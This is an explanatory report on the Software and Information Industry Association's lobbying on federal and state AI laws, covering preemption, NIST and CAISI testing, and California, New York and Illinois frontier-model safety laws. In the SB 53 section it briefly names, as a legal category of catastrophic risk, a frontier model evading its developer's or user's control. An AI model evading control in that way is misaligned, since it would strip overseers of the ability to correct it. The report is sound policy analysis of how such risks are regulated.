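# The Software and Information Industry Association and its lobbying on AI legislation

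## What is SIIA, and who speaks for it on AI?

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a trade association in Washington, D.C. Its more than 350 member companies include AI developers, software makers, academic publishers and sellers of financial data. Companies in related businesses pay to join a trade association so that a shared staff can do work that few of them would do as well alone. Some of that work is commercial. Cause IQ's *Program areas at SIIA* lists conferences, salary surveys, publications and divisions where members in one trade, such as education technology, can meet. The rest is political. The staff read bills, settle on a position the members can accept, and present it to legislators and regulators under the association's name.

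### Origins

Ken Wasch founded the Software Publishers Association in 1984, when software came on disks that anyone with a second drive could copy. The group became best known for fighting this copying. For its 1992 campaign, "Don't Copy That Floppy," it mailed schools a rap video on VHS. By 1995 it had more than 1,100 software companies as members. In *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr* (2026), SIIA's current president, Chris Mohr, dates its work helping members enforce their rights to the mid-1990s. The association still does this work.

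On January 1, 1999, the group merged with the Information Industry Association, which represented information publishers, and took its present name. Wasch ran the combined association from the old software group's offices.

Soon after the merger, SIIA took sides among its own members and lost Microsoft. Microsoft had joined the software group in 1986 and become its largest member, but it resigned in 2000 after SIIA sided against it in the federal government's antitrust case.

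### Members on both sides

SIIA's own counts of its membership have gradually fallen. It reported more than 450 members when it hired Paul Lekas, its present head of policy, some years ago. SIIA's *2025 Policy Priorities* (2025) gives "nearly 400" on one page and "over 400" on another. Lekas (2025), in *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, told a House panel "nearly 400" in December 2025, and six months later Mohr told another panel "more than 350". These are round numbers from publicity and testimony, so they show little beyond the direction of change.

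Both men introduce the members by type, without naming any companies: makers of AI models, cloud computing companies, publishers of textbooks and scientific journals, legal research databases, and data analytics firms. SIIA's September 2008 roster gives some idea of the range. It included Adobe, the consulting firm Accenture, the news agency Agence France-Presse, the investment manager AllianceBernstein, and the reference publisher ABC-CLIO, though any of them may have left since.

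SIIA's members include publishers and platforms, which can want opposite things from the same law. A publisher wants strong remedies when someone copies its work, while a platform that carries millions of other people's files wants protection from lawsuits over them. Mohr describes the members as companies that will live under new rules "as claimants and as defendants", and adds that many are content owners in some dealings and service providers in others. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, in which Congress gave each side something. One section bans people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and from trafficking in tools for breaking them. Another gives online services a safe harbor, which shields a company from liability if it meets set conditions. The service must remove infringing material quickly once it knows of it. If the user who posted the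 material objects, the service must restore it within 10 to 14 days, unless it learns that the copyright owner has gone to court.

Other technology groups have a narrower base than SIIA. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) calls itself the leading global association of the enterprise software industry, which sells to businesses and governments. In late 2025 it added Amadeus, Avalara, Cohesity, PTC and Veeam, which all fit that description. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice mainly represent internet and computing companies, and both sue states over online laws. TechNet is a network of technology executives. SIIA often works with these groups, and it filed a brief supporting NetChoice's challenge to a California children's online safety law.

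In its 2025 priorities, SIIA called itself the only association to represent both the companies that build and use AI and those that create the information AI relies on. In 2026, Mohr called it "somewhat unique" among technology trade associations. His claim is easier to defend, since a large company can be both a publisher and a platform, and other groups have such members too. Still, publishers are a much bigger part of SIIA than of the groups it usually signs letters with, which limits how far it can side with those groups on copyright.

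### The people

Wasch led the association until he retired. WatersTechnology's *FISD Parent SIIA Gets New CEO, Wasch Retires* described his successor, Jeff Joseph, as a communications specialist with 20 years at industry associations, including the Consumer Technology Association. Mohr had taken over as president by January 2025, and he signs SIIA's federal lobbying reports. On June 30, 2026, he appeared as president and chief executive before the House Judiciary Committee's intellectual property subcommittee to argue over digital replicas (realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness) and foreign piracy sites.

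Lekas came to SIIA from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up to advise on AI and defense, where he was director of research and analysis. Before that he was a deputy general counsel at the Defense Department and general counsel of a national commission on military and public service. He began his career at the law firms WilmerHale and Shearman & Sterling. Joseph praised Lekas's "strong ties to Capitol Hill" when announcing the hire. SIIA hired him as a senior vice president, and by December 2025 he was executive vice president for global public policy and government affairs.

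Lekas is the only lobbyist listed under all five issues in SIIA's *Lobbying Report* (2026): computing, education, consumer issues, copyright and patents, and science. The report covers the last quarter of 2025, and Mohr signed it on January 20, 2026.

Bethany Abbate is SIIA's AI specialist. Its January 2025 staff list named her as manager of AI policy, and the lobbying report a year later lists her under computing and science. On January 27, 2025, she also spoke to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, where state legislators compare drafts of AI bills. She went through a model bill, Connecticut's variation on it and a Texas proposal, often one definition at a time.

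### The terms they argue over

Abbate's main request that day depended on a distinction in most AI legislation between a *developer*, who builds an AI model, and a *deployer*, who uses it in a product or a decision. If a bank licenses a language model to help screen loan applications, the company that trained the model is the developer and the bank is the deployer. (One company can be both.) Abbate (2025), in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, argued that deployers should have the duty to tell consumers about an AI system, because developers often do not know where their models will end up. That is reasonable for a notice to a loan applicant, but it works less well for duties that depend on how someone trained or tested the model, because the bank lacks that information. Abbate also asked the states to use only these two terms, because some bills had added "distributors" and "integrators", and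 in the Texas draft she could not tell which of three parties was responsible for what.

A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. *Frontier models* are the most capable foundation models of their time, and laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. A law on foundation models can apply to many more developers than a law on frontier models, which applies to only a handful of very large ones.

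*Preemption* is a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter. Mohr's testimony gives two contrasting examples. Federal copyright law preempts state law, so one set of rules covers the country. The right to control commercial use of one's own name and face comes from state statutes and court decisions, so it varies from state to state. SIIA wants AI law to work more like copyright law, and its Federal AI Legislative Roadmap, published in December 2025, explains how. Preemption takes power from state legislatures whether or not Congress replaces their laws with equally strict ones, so its effect on AI regulation depends largely on what the federal law contains.

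SIIA supports two federal bodies that work on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on how organizations can find, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models together with their developers. In its 2025 priorities, SIIA asked the government to reward companies for adopting the framework rather than write prescriptive rules. It also asked the government to keep model testing voluntary and to fund it well enough that the United States would not end up leaving it to foreign governments.

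### How the lobbying works

The tools differ mostly in when they are useful. Testimony comes early, while a committee is still deciding what a bill should contain. The committee invites witnesses, who file a written statement and then take questions. Lekas testified in December 2025 on a package of children's online safety bills. He endorsed the general aim and some provisions, but warned that the "duty of care" in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would probably violate the First Amendment.

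Once Congress or the president assigns a subject to a federal agency, lobbying shifts to written comments. The agency must normally publish a draft rule and consider public comments before making it final, and a company that later sues over the rule can point to objections the agency dismissed. In 2024 SIIA filed a response to a proposed rule under two executive orders, one of them President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It later cited that response when it argued against export controls on AI models and cloud services.

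Coalition letters show legislators that several groups share an objection. On June 16, 2026, SIIA, CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet wrote jointly to the leaders of both parties on the House and Senate judiciary committees about the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas. The Senate committee voted two days later and approved the bill without opposition.

After a legislature passes a bill, a lobby can still ask the governor to veto it. SIIA sent a veto request to New York's governor over the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Redlines, the most exacting lobbying tool, are copies of a bill with the lobbyist's own deletions and insertions marked in the text, ready for a legislator's staff to paste in. SIIA has drawn these up for the NO FAKES Act. They are also the most useful tool for anyone studying a lobby because they show the exact wording it wants, whereas in a letter it can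 simply ask for "clarity".

### Money, and what the figures miss

Federal law requires organizations that lobby Congress or the executive branch to report every quarter on the subjects they lobby on, their lobbyists and their spending. SIIA reported seven in-house lobbyists for the last quarter of 2025. Their AI work covered preemption, four executive orders and several bills, and they lobbied both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission. A filing with the U.S. Senate also lists SIIA as a client of TwinLogic Strategies, a Washington-area lobbying firm.

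SIIA's usual allies TechNet and NetChoice spent $440,000 and $60,000 respectively on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but the numbers come from the groups' own filings. The largest companies do far more lobbying of their own. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in the same quarter.

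Lobbying totals should not be read as a ranking of influence. NetChoice's total was $60,000, but the group does much of its work in court, and lawsuits do not count as lobbying. SIIA also has "strategic litigation" among its policy areas, and its lobbying total would not include the cost of a brief or any campaign money. Technology companies put more than $190 million into political committees for the 2026 midterm elections, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

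The totals are also rough. Filers round to the nearest $10,000, and ProPublica notes that they don't have to disclose amounts under $3,000 a quarter for a lobbying firm, or $13,000 for an organization with its own lobbyists. These thresholds rise with inflation. An organization's total should already include what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports to it counts that money twice. Filers can also choose their accounting method. One method follows the lobbying law's definitions and excludes work on state legislation, while another uses a tax code definition that includes it, so two groups with identical budgets can report different totals.

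The omission of state work is serious because SIIA is so active in state capitals. Disclosure rules differ by state, and a list of the positions a group has taken is often better evidence than its disclosures. CalMatters' *Software & Information Industry Association* page, part of the news outlet's database on the California legislature, lists the positions SIIA's representatives have taken on individual California bills.

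## What does SIIA want Congress and federal agencies to do about AI?

Since 2023, SIIA has asked Congress to pass a national AI law that displaces state AI laws, leaves most oversight to the agencies that already regulate each industry, and creates no new regulator. Its position on the most capable models has changed much more. In 2023 it thought regulating general-purpose AI during development was pointless, but by the end of 2025 foundation model oversight was one of the four pillars of its program.

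### The 2023 Blueprint

SIIA's *Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI*, published in July 2023, proposed a federal law for "high-risk" AI systems. It defined these as systems meant for uses that carry a material risk of significantly harming people or property, or of endangering access to essential services. The definition came from an SIIA member that the paper did not name. SIIA said it had to offer one because neither the NIST framework nor the European Union's proposed AI Act defined the term. The EU proposal had no one-sentence definition, but it did list high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring.

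Under this definition, risk depends on what a system is for. A lender's credit-scoring tool would probably count, but the language model underneath it might not, because its developer built it for no specific purpose. SIIA wanted existing agencies to decide such questions in their own fields, such as housing, health, employment and education, in consultation with NIST. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already oversees medical devices that use AI and would build on that work. For most other AI systems, SIIA thought self-assessment and transparency would be enough.

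SIIA also asked Congress to focus on oversight and not add enforcement powers. It argued that the main civil rights and lending laws are *technology-neutral*, meaning they apply whatever tool someone used to break them. This is a fair point about a bank whose software discriminates, since the bank is liable whether or not it used software to do so. The argument is weaker for duties that apply before any harm occurs. SIIA did not explain what would happen to a company that skipped a required risk assessment but broke none of the older laws.

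SIIA called regulating general-purpose AI systems at the development stage "a fool's errand", partly because open-source distribution was making them so widely available. It preferred rules against specific harmful uses that existing law did not cover.

### The 2024 letter

Fifteen months later, SIIA was asking for a federal body devoted to frontier models. In SIIA's *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), a letter dated October 29, Mohr urged the leaders of both parties to pass about twenty bills in the two months Congress had left. Most would have funded research, standards or education, including shared computing power for academic researchers, Energy Department facilities for testing AI, a NIST database of AI vulnerabilities, and AI literacy in schools. Two would have placed duties or liability on private parties, by requiring disclaimers on AI-generated political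 advertisements and by making people liable for creating or sharing sexual deepfakes. None of the bills would have required developers to do anything before releasing a model.

The list began with two alternative bills, one in each chamber, to authorize the frontier-model body. It was called the AI Safety Institute in the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the Center for AI Reliability in the House bill. One reason SIIA gave for supporting the new body was that it would help "preempt state legislation" that might otherwise bring onerous regulation and liability. A voluntary testing office would not legally displace any state law, but SIIA hoped states would hold back if they saw the federal government acting. Congress passed neither bill, so this was never tested, and in 2025 California and New York passed their own frontier-model laws.

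In the letter, SIIA urged Congress to avoid one bill, the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it possible to require export licenses for AI models. SIIA said it shared the bill's goals but feared that licensing would hold back American companies and help foreign competitors. It asked Congress to give the Safety Institute time to develop a more precise approach.

### NIST and the testing center

SIIA likes NIST partly because it has no regulatory power. The Blueprint praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as the result of an open, 18-month process, and counted NIST's "non-regulatory" status among its strengths. SIIA later recommended the framework, along with international ISO standards, to the White House budget office as a basis for government purchases of AI. Using the framework this way makes it less voluntary, since a company that wants a contract has to follow it. SIIA seems comfortable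 with this kind of pressure, which a company can avoid by not bidding.

SIIA asked Congress to give the Commerce Department the authority and money to run the AI Safety Institute, which began inside NIST without a statute establishing it. SIIA also joined the institute's consortium. When the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, SIIA called it "a necessary step" and then signed a joint letter pressing for a vote before the session ended. In its own October letter, SIIA complained that NIST was drawing on other resources to run the institute and that the institute had far less funding than its British counterpart.

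A statute would also protect the institute from a change of president. Without one, an executive decision can end its mission, and the Trump administration did rename it CAISI. SIIA continued to support the institute under the new administration. According to SIIA's *Monthly Policy Newsletter* (2025), it led a coalition letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in March 2025, with a copy to the White House science office. In February 2026 it backed a bill to put CAISI into law. Other industry-minded groups have made the same case. In statements that Senator Todd Young's office collected for the Future of AI Innovation Act, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation urged Congress to pass the bill "this session".

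Federal policy in 2026 went partly against SIIA. SIIA had wanted voluntary testing at the Commerce Department. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes an executive order that instead put the National Security Agency in charge of voluntary pre-release testing of frontier models for offensive cyber capabilities. On June 12, the administration also turned to export controls, which SIIA had argued against for two years, over worries about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. Senior officials had even considered requiring models to be licensed before release, much as drugs must be approved.

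### The Roadmap, and which state laws would fall

SIIA's Federal AI Legislative Roadmap of December 2025 has four pillars: foundation model oversight, rules on deployment, harmonization, and infrastructure.

The main change in SIIA's requests since 2023 is its support for foundation model oversight, which had no equivalent in the Blueprint and grew out of SIIA's support for the Safety Institute. In its 2025 priorities, SIIA asked for voluntary testing, with clear roles for NIST, the institute and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, and protection for companies' sensitive information.

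SIIA's 2025 priorities keep the Blueprint's approach to deployment rules, which is to regulate AI by sector and by use, but their tone is softer. The Blueprint would have agencies write "targeted requirements" for high-risk systems, while the 2025 priorities call for "light-touch regulation" and don't use the term "high risk".

The Blueprint covered harmonization in a section on aligning rules at home and abroad, which included the demand for preemption. SIIA's infrastructure requests have the longest written record and the fewest opponents. SIIA has asked for federal research money and shared computing resources in all of these documents.

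On preemption, the issue that matters most to the states, SIIA distinguishes between laws that single out AI and laws that are technology-neutral. In the Blueprint, it asked Congress to preempt state law "on AI oversight" and objected in particular to state bills that mandate accountability measures for AI systems. It did not object to technology-neutral laws. In a later discussion of children's safety, Lekas pointed to laws against unfair and deceptive practices as a good route for enforcement.

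Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would limit state regulation of how companies develop models but leave other state AI rules alone, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

| State law | SIIA's test: does it single out AI for oversight? | The June 2026 draft: does it regulate model development? |
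|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law on frontier developers, aimed at catastrophic harm | Yes, so it falls | Yes, so it falls |
| Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination and notice of AI decisions | Yes, so it falls | Mostly no, so much of it survives |
| South Dakota's ban on using deepfakes to influence an election | Unclear: it names the technology but bans a harmful use | No, so it survives |
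| A general state law against consumer fraud | No, so it survives | No, so it survives |

The choice of test matters for Colorado's act, which places duties on developers but also requires notice when AI helps make a consequential decision. The draft might well reach the developer duties, but the notice requirement is a rule about use. Many SIIA members sell or use software for such decisions, so a law confined to model development would leave them with much of the patchwork they complain about. South Dakota's ban is awkward for SIIA for a different reason, because SIIA has supported federal rules on AI in election advertising.

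Colorado's act may not last long enough for Congress to preempt it. According to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), the Justice Department intervened against the act in court, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. By June, Colorado lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement, which the governor was expected to sign.

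### How the federal proposals compare

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 fit SIIA's priorities well. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* says the plan emphasizes innovation, infrastructure and international engagement. SIIA's comments that March had covered infrastructure and global leadership, as well as governance, education and the government's own use of AI. SIIA also put a letter in the record of the Senate's September hearing on the plan. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, since another coalition, the Partnership for AI Infrastructure, noted in the same hearing record that the plan had incorporated its recommendations too.

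On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money, according to States Newsroom's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025). NetChoice called the order "an important step". Lekas was more reserved. He agreed that a centralized, national approach was best, but otherwise mostly described the White House's concerns about barriers to innovation and state interference with interstate commerce. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of Colorado's act, said "the president doesn't have the authority to supersede state law". The order put pressure on states, but only Congress can pass the federal law that SIIA had asked for to replace state laws.

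The order also called for recommendations to Congress, which arrived on March 20, 2026, as the four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Bregman and Mendelsohn write in *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* that it would have Congress override state AI laws that are unduly burdensome or inconsistent with federal policy, but spare some generally applicable laws and the states' control over their own purchases and use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) adds that Congress would displace state law on developers' liability and avoid creating a new rulemaking agency.

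Much of this matches SIIA's program, especially opposing a new agency and leaving general laws in place. The two differ on foundation model oversight, because none of the Framework's six themes, which range from child protection to energy costs to workforce training, deals with testing the most capable models. "Unduly burdensome" is also a looser test than SIIA's. Someone would have to judge the burden of each state law, and companies could wait years for the courts to do it.

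The Great American AI Act fills that gap but goes beyond what SIIA had asked for. It includes third-party audits, whereas SIIA has generally preferred voluntary testing and self-assessment. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that the act's preemption of state law would last three years. SIIA did not mention either provision in its response to the draft. The time limit is a serious problem for a group whose main complaint is uncertainty, because a company designing a compliance program in 2027 would not know whether the fifty states could start legislating again in 2030. But SIIA had reason to be polite. Obernolte had co-chaired the House task force on AI, and SIIA had endorsed the task force's final report, particularly its sector-by-sector approach and its recognition that a single federal framework was needed.

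### Chatbots and children

SIIA does support some binding rules. On December 2, 2025, Lekas asked a House subcommittee for a federal law that would require companies to collect less data from minors, stop targeting advertisements at them, and write risk assessments (Lekas 2025, *Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online*). These requirements are stricter than anything SIIA has proposed for developers of frontier models. Lekas conditioned his support on the law preempting state laws and not allowing individuals to sue under it.

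Lekas said much less about AI chatbots. SIIA was developing its CHAT SAFE principles with its members, covering disclosure, harm mitigation, accountability, reliability, security and adaptability. He asked Congress to align its legislation with them. He wanted requirements to be proportionate to the risk and warned that broad restrictions could cut off educational tools and accessibility features. The package before the subcommittee included two chatbot bills, the SAFE Bots Act and the AWARE Act, but his written testimony took no position on either by name.

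Lekas's argument about age checks also matters for chatbots, because a rule for minors requires some way of knowing who is a minor. Strict verification means collecting documents or face scans from all users, including adults, and that data attracts thieves. Lekas cited a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord that exposed 70,000 government IDs. He accepted verification for sites with a lot of sexually explicit material, which the Supreme Court had upheld that year. For other sites, he preferred estimating a user's age from their face or behavior, though he conceded that this is less certain and prone to bias.

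Nine days later, the subcommittee advanced all 18 bills before it (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*).

### The case against preemption

State legislators of both parties object that Congress would take away their laws before passing anything comparable. About 280 of them signed a letter to Congress in 2025. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, agreed that governments should not overregulate AI but denied that Washington could take away "my right to protect my constituents". Liz Larson, the South Dakota Democrat who wrote her state's deepfake law, argued that preemption would stop states from learning from one another's attempts. State lawmakers wrote again in June 2026 to oppose the three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

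Federal preemption could displace many state AI laws. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that states introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145. At the December hearing, Representative Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, asked colleagues to let states keep responding to fast-changing products such as chatbots (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2025). Safety advocates may oppose preemption even when they like the federal rules that come with it. LawAI considered the Great American AI Act's framework for frontier models strong, but judged the draft as a whole worse than nothing because of preemption.

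SIIA replies that different state rules raise costs, confuse consumers and leave gaps because, as Lekas told the House panel, the internet does not stop at state lines. A federal minimum would close the gaps and still let states go further. Only reducing the cost of complying with many different rules requires a federal maximum, which preemption provides. SIIA cites consumer privacy, where Congress has passed no comprehensive law and companies must follow a growing number of state laws. That example supports its claim about cost, but it also shows that Congress can leave differing state laws in place for years.

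A Carnegie Endowment study of earlier preemption fights (2025) found that differences between state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption, which weakens the argument from cost alone. It also found that Congress seldom displaces state law without a federal replacement. Successful deals tend to be bipartisan, and they come when an industry fears the spread of state rules more than any single federal rule. SIIA offers a replacement, but for frontier models it consists largely of voluntary testing, which gives legislators from California or New York little reason to give up a binding state law. The June draft, which includes audits, looks more like the deals that have succeeded.

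The Business Software Alliance (2026) has proposed a narrower form of preemption under the slogan "Preempt With Precision". Congress would displace state law only on the specific AI issues for which it sets a national approach. This is easier to defend than SIIA's broader demand, because a federal rule would replace each preempted state law. It would also be slower, and companies would face differing state laws in the meantime.

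As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that preempts state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December lawmakers kept preemption out of the annual defense bill, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported. By August 2026, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), the argument over whether states should keep the power to legislate on AI was threatening to crowd out work on a federal framework altogether. The pending bills will lapse when a new Congress begins in January.

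## How does SIIA lobby on state and city AI bills?

While Congress has debated whether to preempt state AI laws, SIIA has had to respond to state bills one at a time. It has asked states to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government. It has mostly sought narrower definitions and less liability in bills about uses of AI, such as chatbots and automated decisions about consumers.

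### California tries twice

SIIA joined seven other organizations in opposing California's SB 1047 early on, partly because the bill regulated AI technology itself rather than high-risk uses of it. The 2024 bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers determine that a frontier model was safe before they began training it. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) also objected to the bill's identity checks on customers and its shutdown requirements.

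In August, Lekas acknowledged "positive changes" to the bill in an SIIA statement but still asked legislators to "hit pause". On August 30, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They argued that the threat of liability can make developers ensure safety only if a model's risk can be measured, and that no standards for measuring it existed. This is a good argument against punishing developers for missing an undefined level of safety, but a weaker one against making them publish their own tests, which is roughly what California tried next.

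Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, though not necessarily for SIIA's reasons. According to CIO Dive, one of his complaints was that the bill failed to address smaller AI developers, whereas SIIA thought its requirements for large ones were already too demanding. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had also objected, telling the speaker of the California Assembly that even the amended bill had "substantial problems".

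Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to write and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. This definition doesn't cover biased hiring software or a chatbot that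 encourages one teenager's suicide, so states have written separate bills for those problems.

SIIA welcomed SB 53 with reservations. Among its usual allies, the Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed the bill outright, while CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. Late changes listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of models used only inside a company out of public view. The changes also preempted local regulation by stopping California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

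### New York's RAISE Act

SIIA opposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In May 2025 it signed a letter to legislative leaders with seven other groups (including NetChoice and CCIA) and one individual. The letter, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, objects to annual independent audits, liability for other people's misuse of a model, fines based on a company's computing budget and headcount, and the bill's reach beyond New York.

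The signatories also warned that the bill would hurt start-ups, and said New York had more than 2,000 of them. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, replied that it covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the most advanced systems (Gounardes, in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*). The version that passed in June applied only to companies with more than $100 million in computing costs, which excluded nearly all start-ups.

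The signatories also overstated developers' liability, at least under the bill that passed, when they compared it to blaming a carmaker for every accident on the road. The harm had to be a probable consequence of the developer's conduct, and that conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

In July, SIIA asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. She instead proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's wording, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts. Legislators negotiated some of their own provisions back in. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley compares the versions in detail, and the main differences are these:

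| | California's SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Annual independent audit | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
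| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | Yes | No |

SIIA wanted Governor Hochul to veto New York's AI safety and transparency bill. She signed it, but the final version dropped the audit requirement and the release ban and cut the penalties by 90%. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after "pressure from the technology industry". SIIA was only one source of that pressure.

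The amendments also added burdens for large developers, which must file ownership details and pay fees to help fund a new state office that can write further reporting rules. Route Fifty quotes the other sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, as saying the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### Lekas's case against state frontier laws

In an October 2025 essay on SB 53, Lekas argued that the law would create a false sense of security, misuse state resources and fragment regulation. He also argued that states lack the necessary national security expertise.

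The worry about false security is serious because a company can publish a careful safety plan and file every report on time while its model remains dangerous. Gounardes defended RAISE by saying it would hold companies "to their own commitments". Bores argued in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that a company that takes safety seriously loses ground to rivals that skip steps, so everyone needs a minimum standard. Neither argument shows that the companies' commitments are good enough.

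Audits would help somewhat. Illinois passed an audit requirement in 2026. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company with weak standards could pass. But an audit should catch a company that ignores its published plan, which is the most obvious way for such a plan to mislead the public. SIIA's opposition to audits in New York weakens any complaint it makes that nobody verifies the paperwork.

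The false security objection also counts against the federal rules that SIIA wants, because a federal disclosure law would produce the same sort of documents, with the same weakness. Testing at CAISI is better in one respect, since outside experts examine the model instead of relying on the company's account of it. But SIIA wants the testing to stay voluntary, so a developer could skip it. In their letter on SB 1047, SIIA and CTA described the science of measuring frontier model safety as being in its "infancy". Passing an immature test could create as much false security as publishing a plan. Lekas's objection is a reason for stronger verification, but not for preferring federal rules to California's.

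New York and Illinois address the complaint about state resources by charging developers a fee. The complaint is stronger in California, which has no equivalent fee. But California was not duplicating federal work in October 2025, because Congress had not required frontier developers to report anything similar.

The argument that state AI laws are fragmented was stronger before New York copied California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. California and New York also let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following federal ones, if the state accepts those as equivalent or stricter. Gounardes and Bores (2025) had argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Europe had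 already shown such duties to be workable, because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily agreed to follow the European Union's AI code of practice.

Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). One critic, quoted by Capitol News Illinois, complained that the bill broke with a plan for three states to follow the same framework. TechNet objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work (Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

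A developer can probably meet most of the requirements of all three laws by following the strictest version of each requirement. This adds some burden, but the laws are far from being fifty incompatible regimes. New York's new office could still make the laws differ more by issuing its own rules.

Lekas's best point is about national security expertise. Judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge, much of it secret and held by the federal government. But California and New York leave that assessment to the developers, and state officials mainly receive the results. That takes less expertise than licensing a model would, though officials still need some to recognize an alarming report. New York arguably made that harder when it moved oversight from its homeland security division to its Department of Financial Services. The department has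 experience with reports of cyberattacks, which is useful for only some of the risks the law covers.

### Bills on how people use AI

SIIA's objections to bills on uses of AI are more often about wording. In January 2025, Abbate asked the multistate working group to limit "algorithmic discrimination" in its model bill to measurable, demonstrable harm. She also wanted a narrower definition of the educational decisions covered, because cautious schools might otherwise give up tools for personalized learning and teacher support. The change on discrimination would make the law more predictable for companies but harder for people to use, since a rejected job applicant rarely has the data to measure how a hiring system treats different groups.

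Abbate asked Connecticut legislators to delete a section of their version of the bill on labeling AI-generated content, arguing that developers cannot ensure that people downstream comply. She also wanted limits on the technical documents that developers must give to third parties and the state attorney general. On the Texas bill, she asked for clearer protection for open-source developers and questioned the role of a proposed AI council with power to write rules. She also warned that the Texas exemption for systems with "human oversight" could create loopholes, so not all her suggestions would have weakened the bills.

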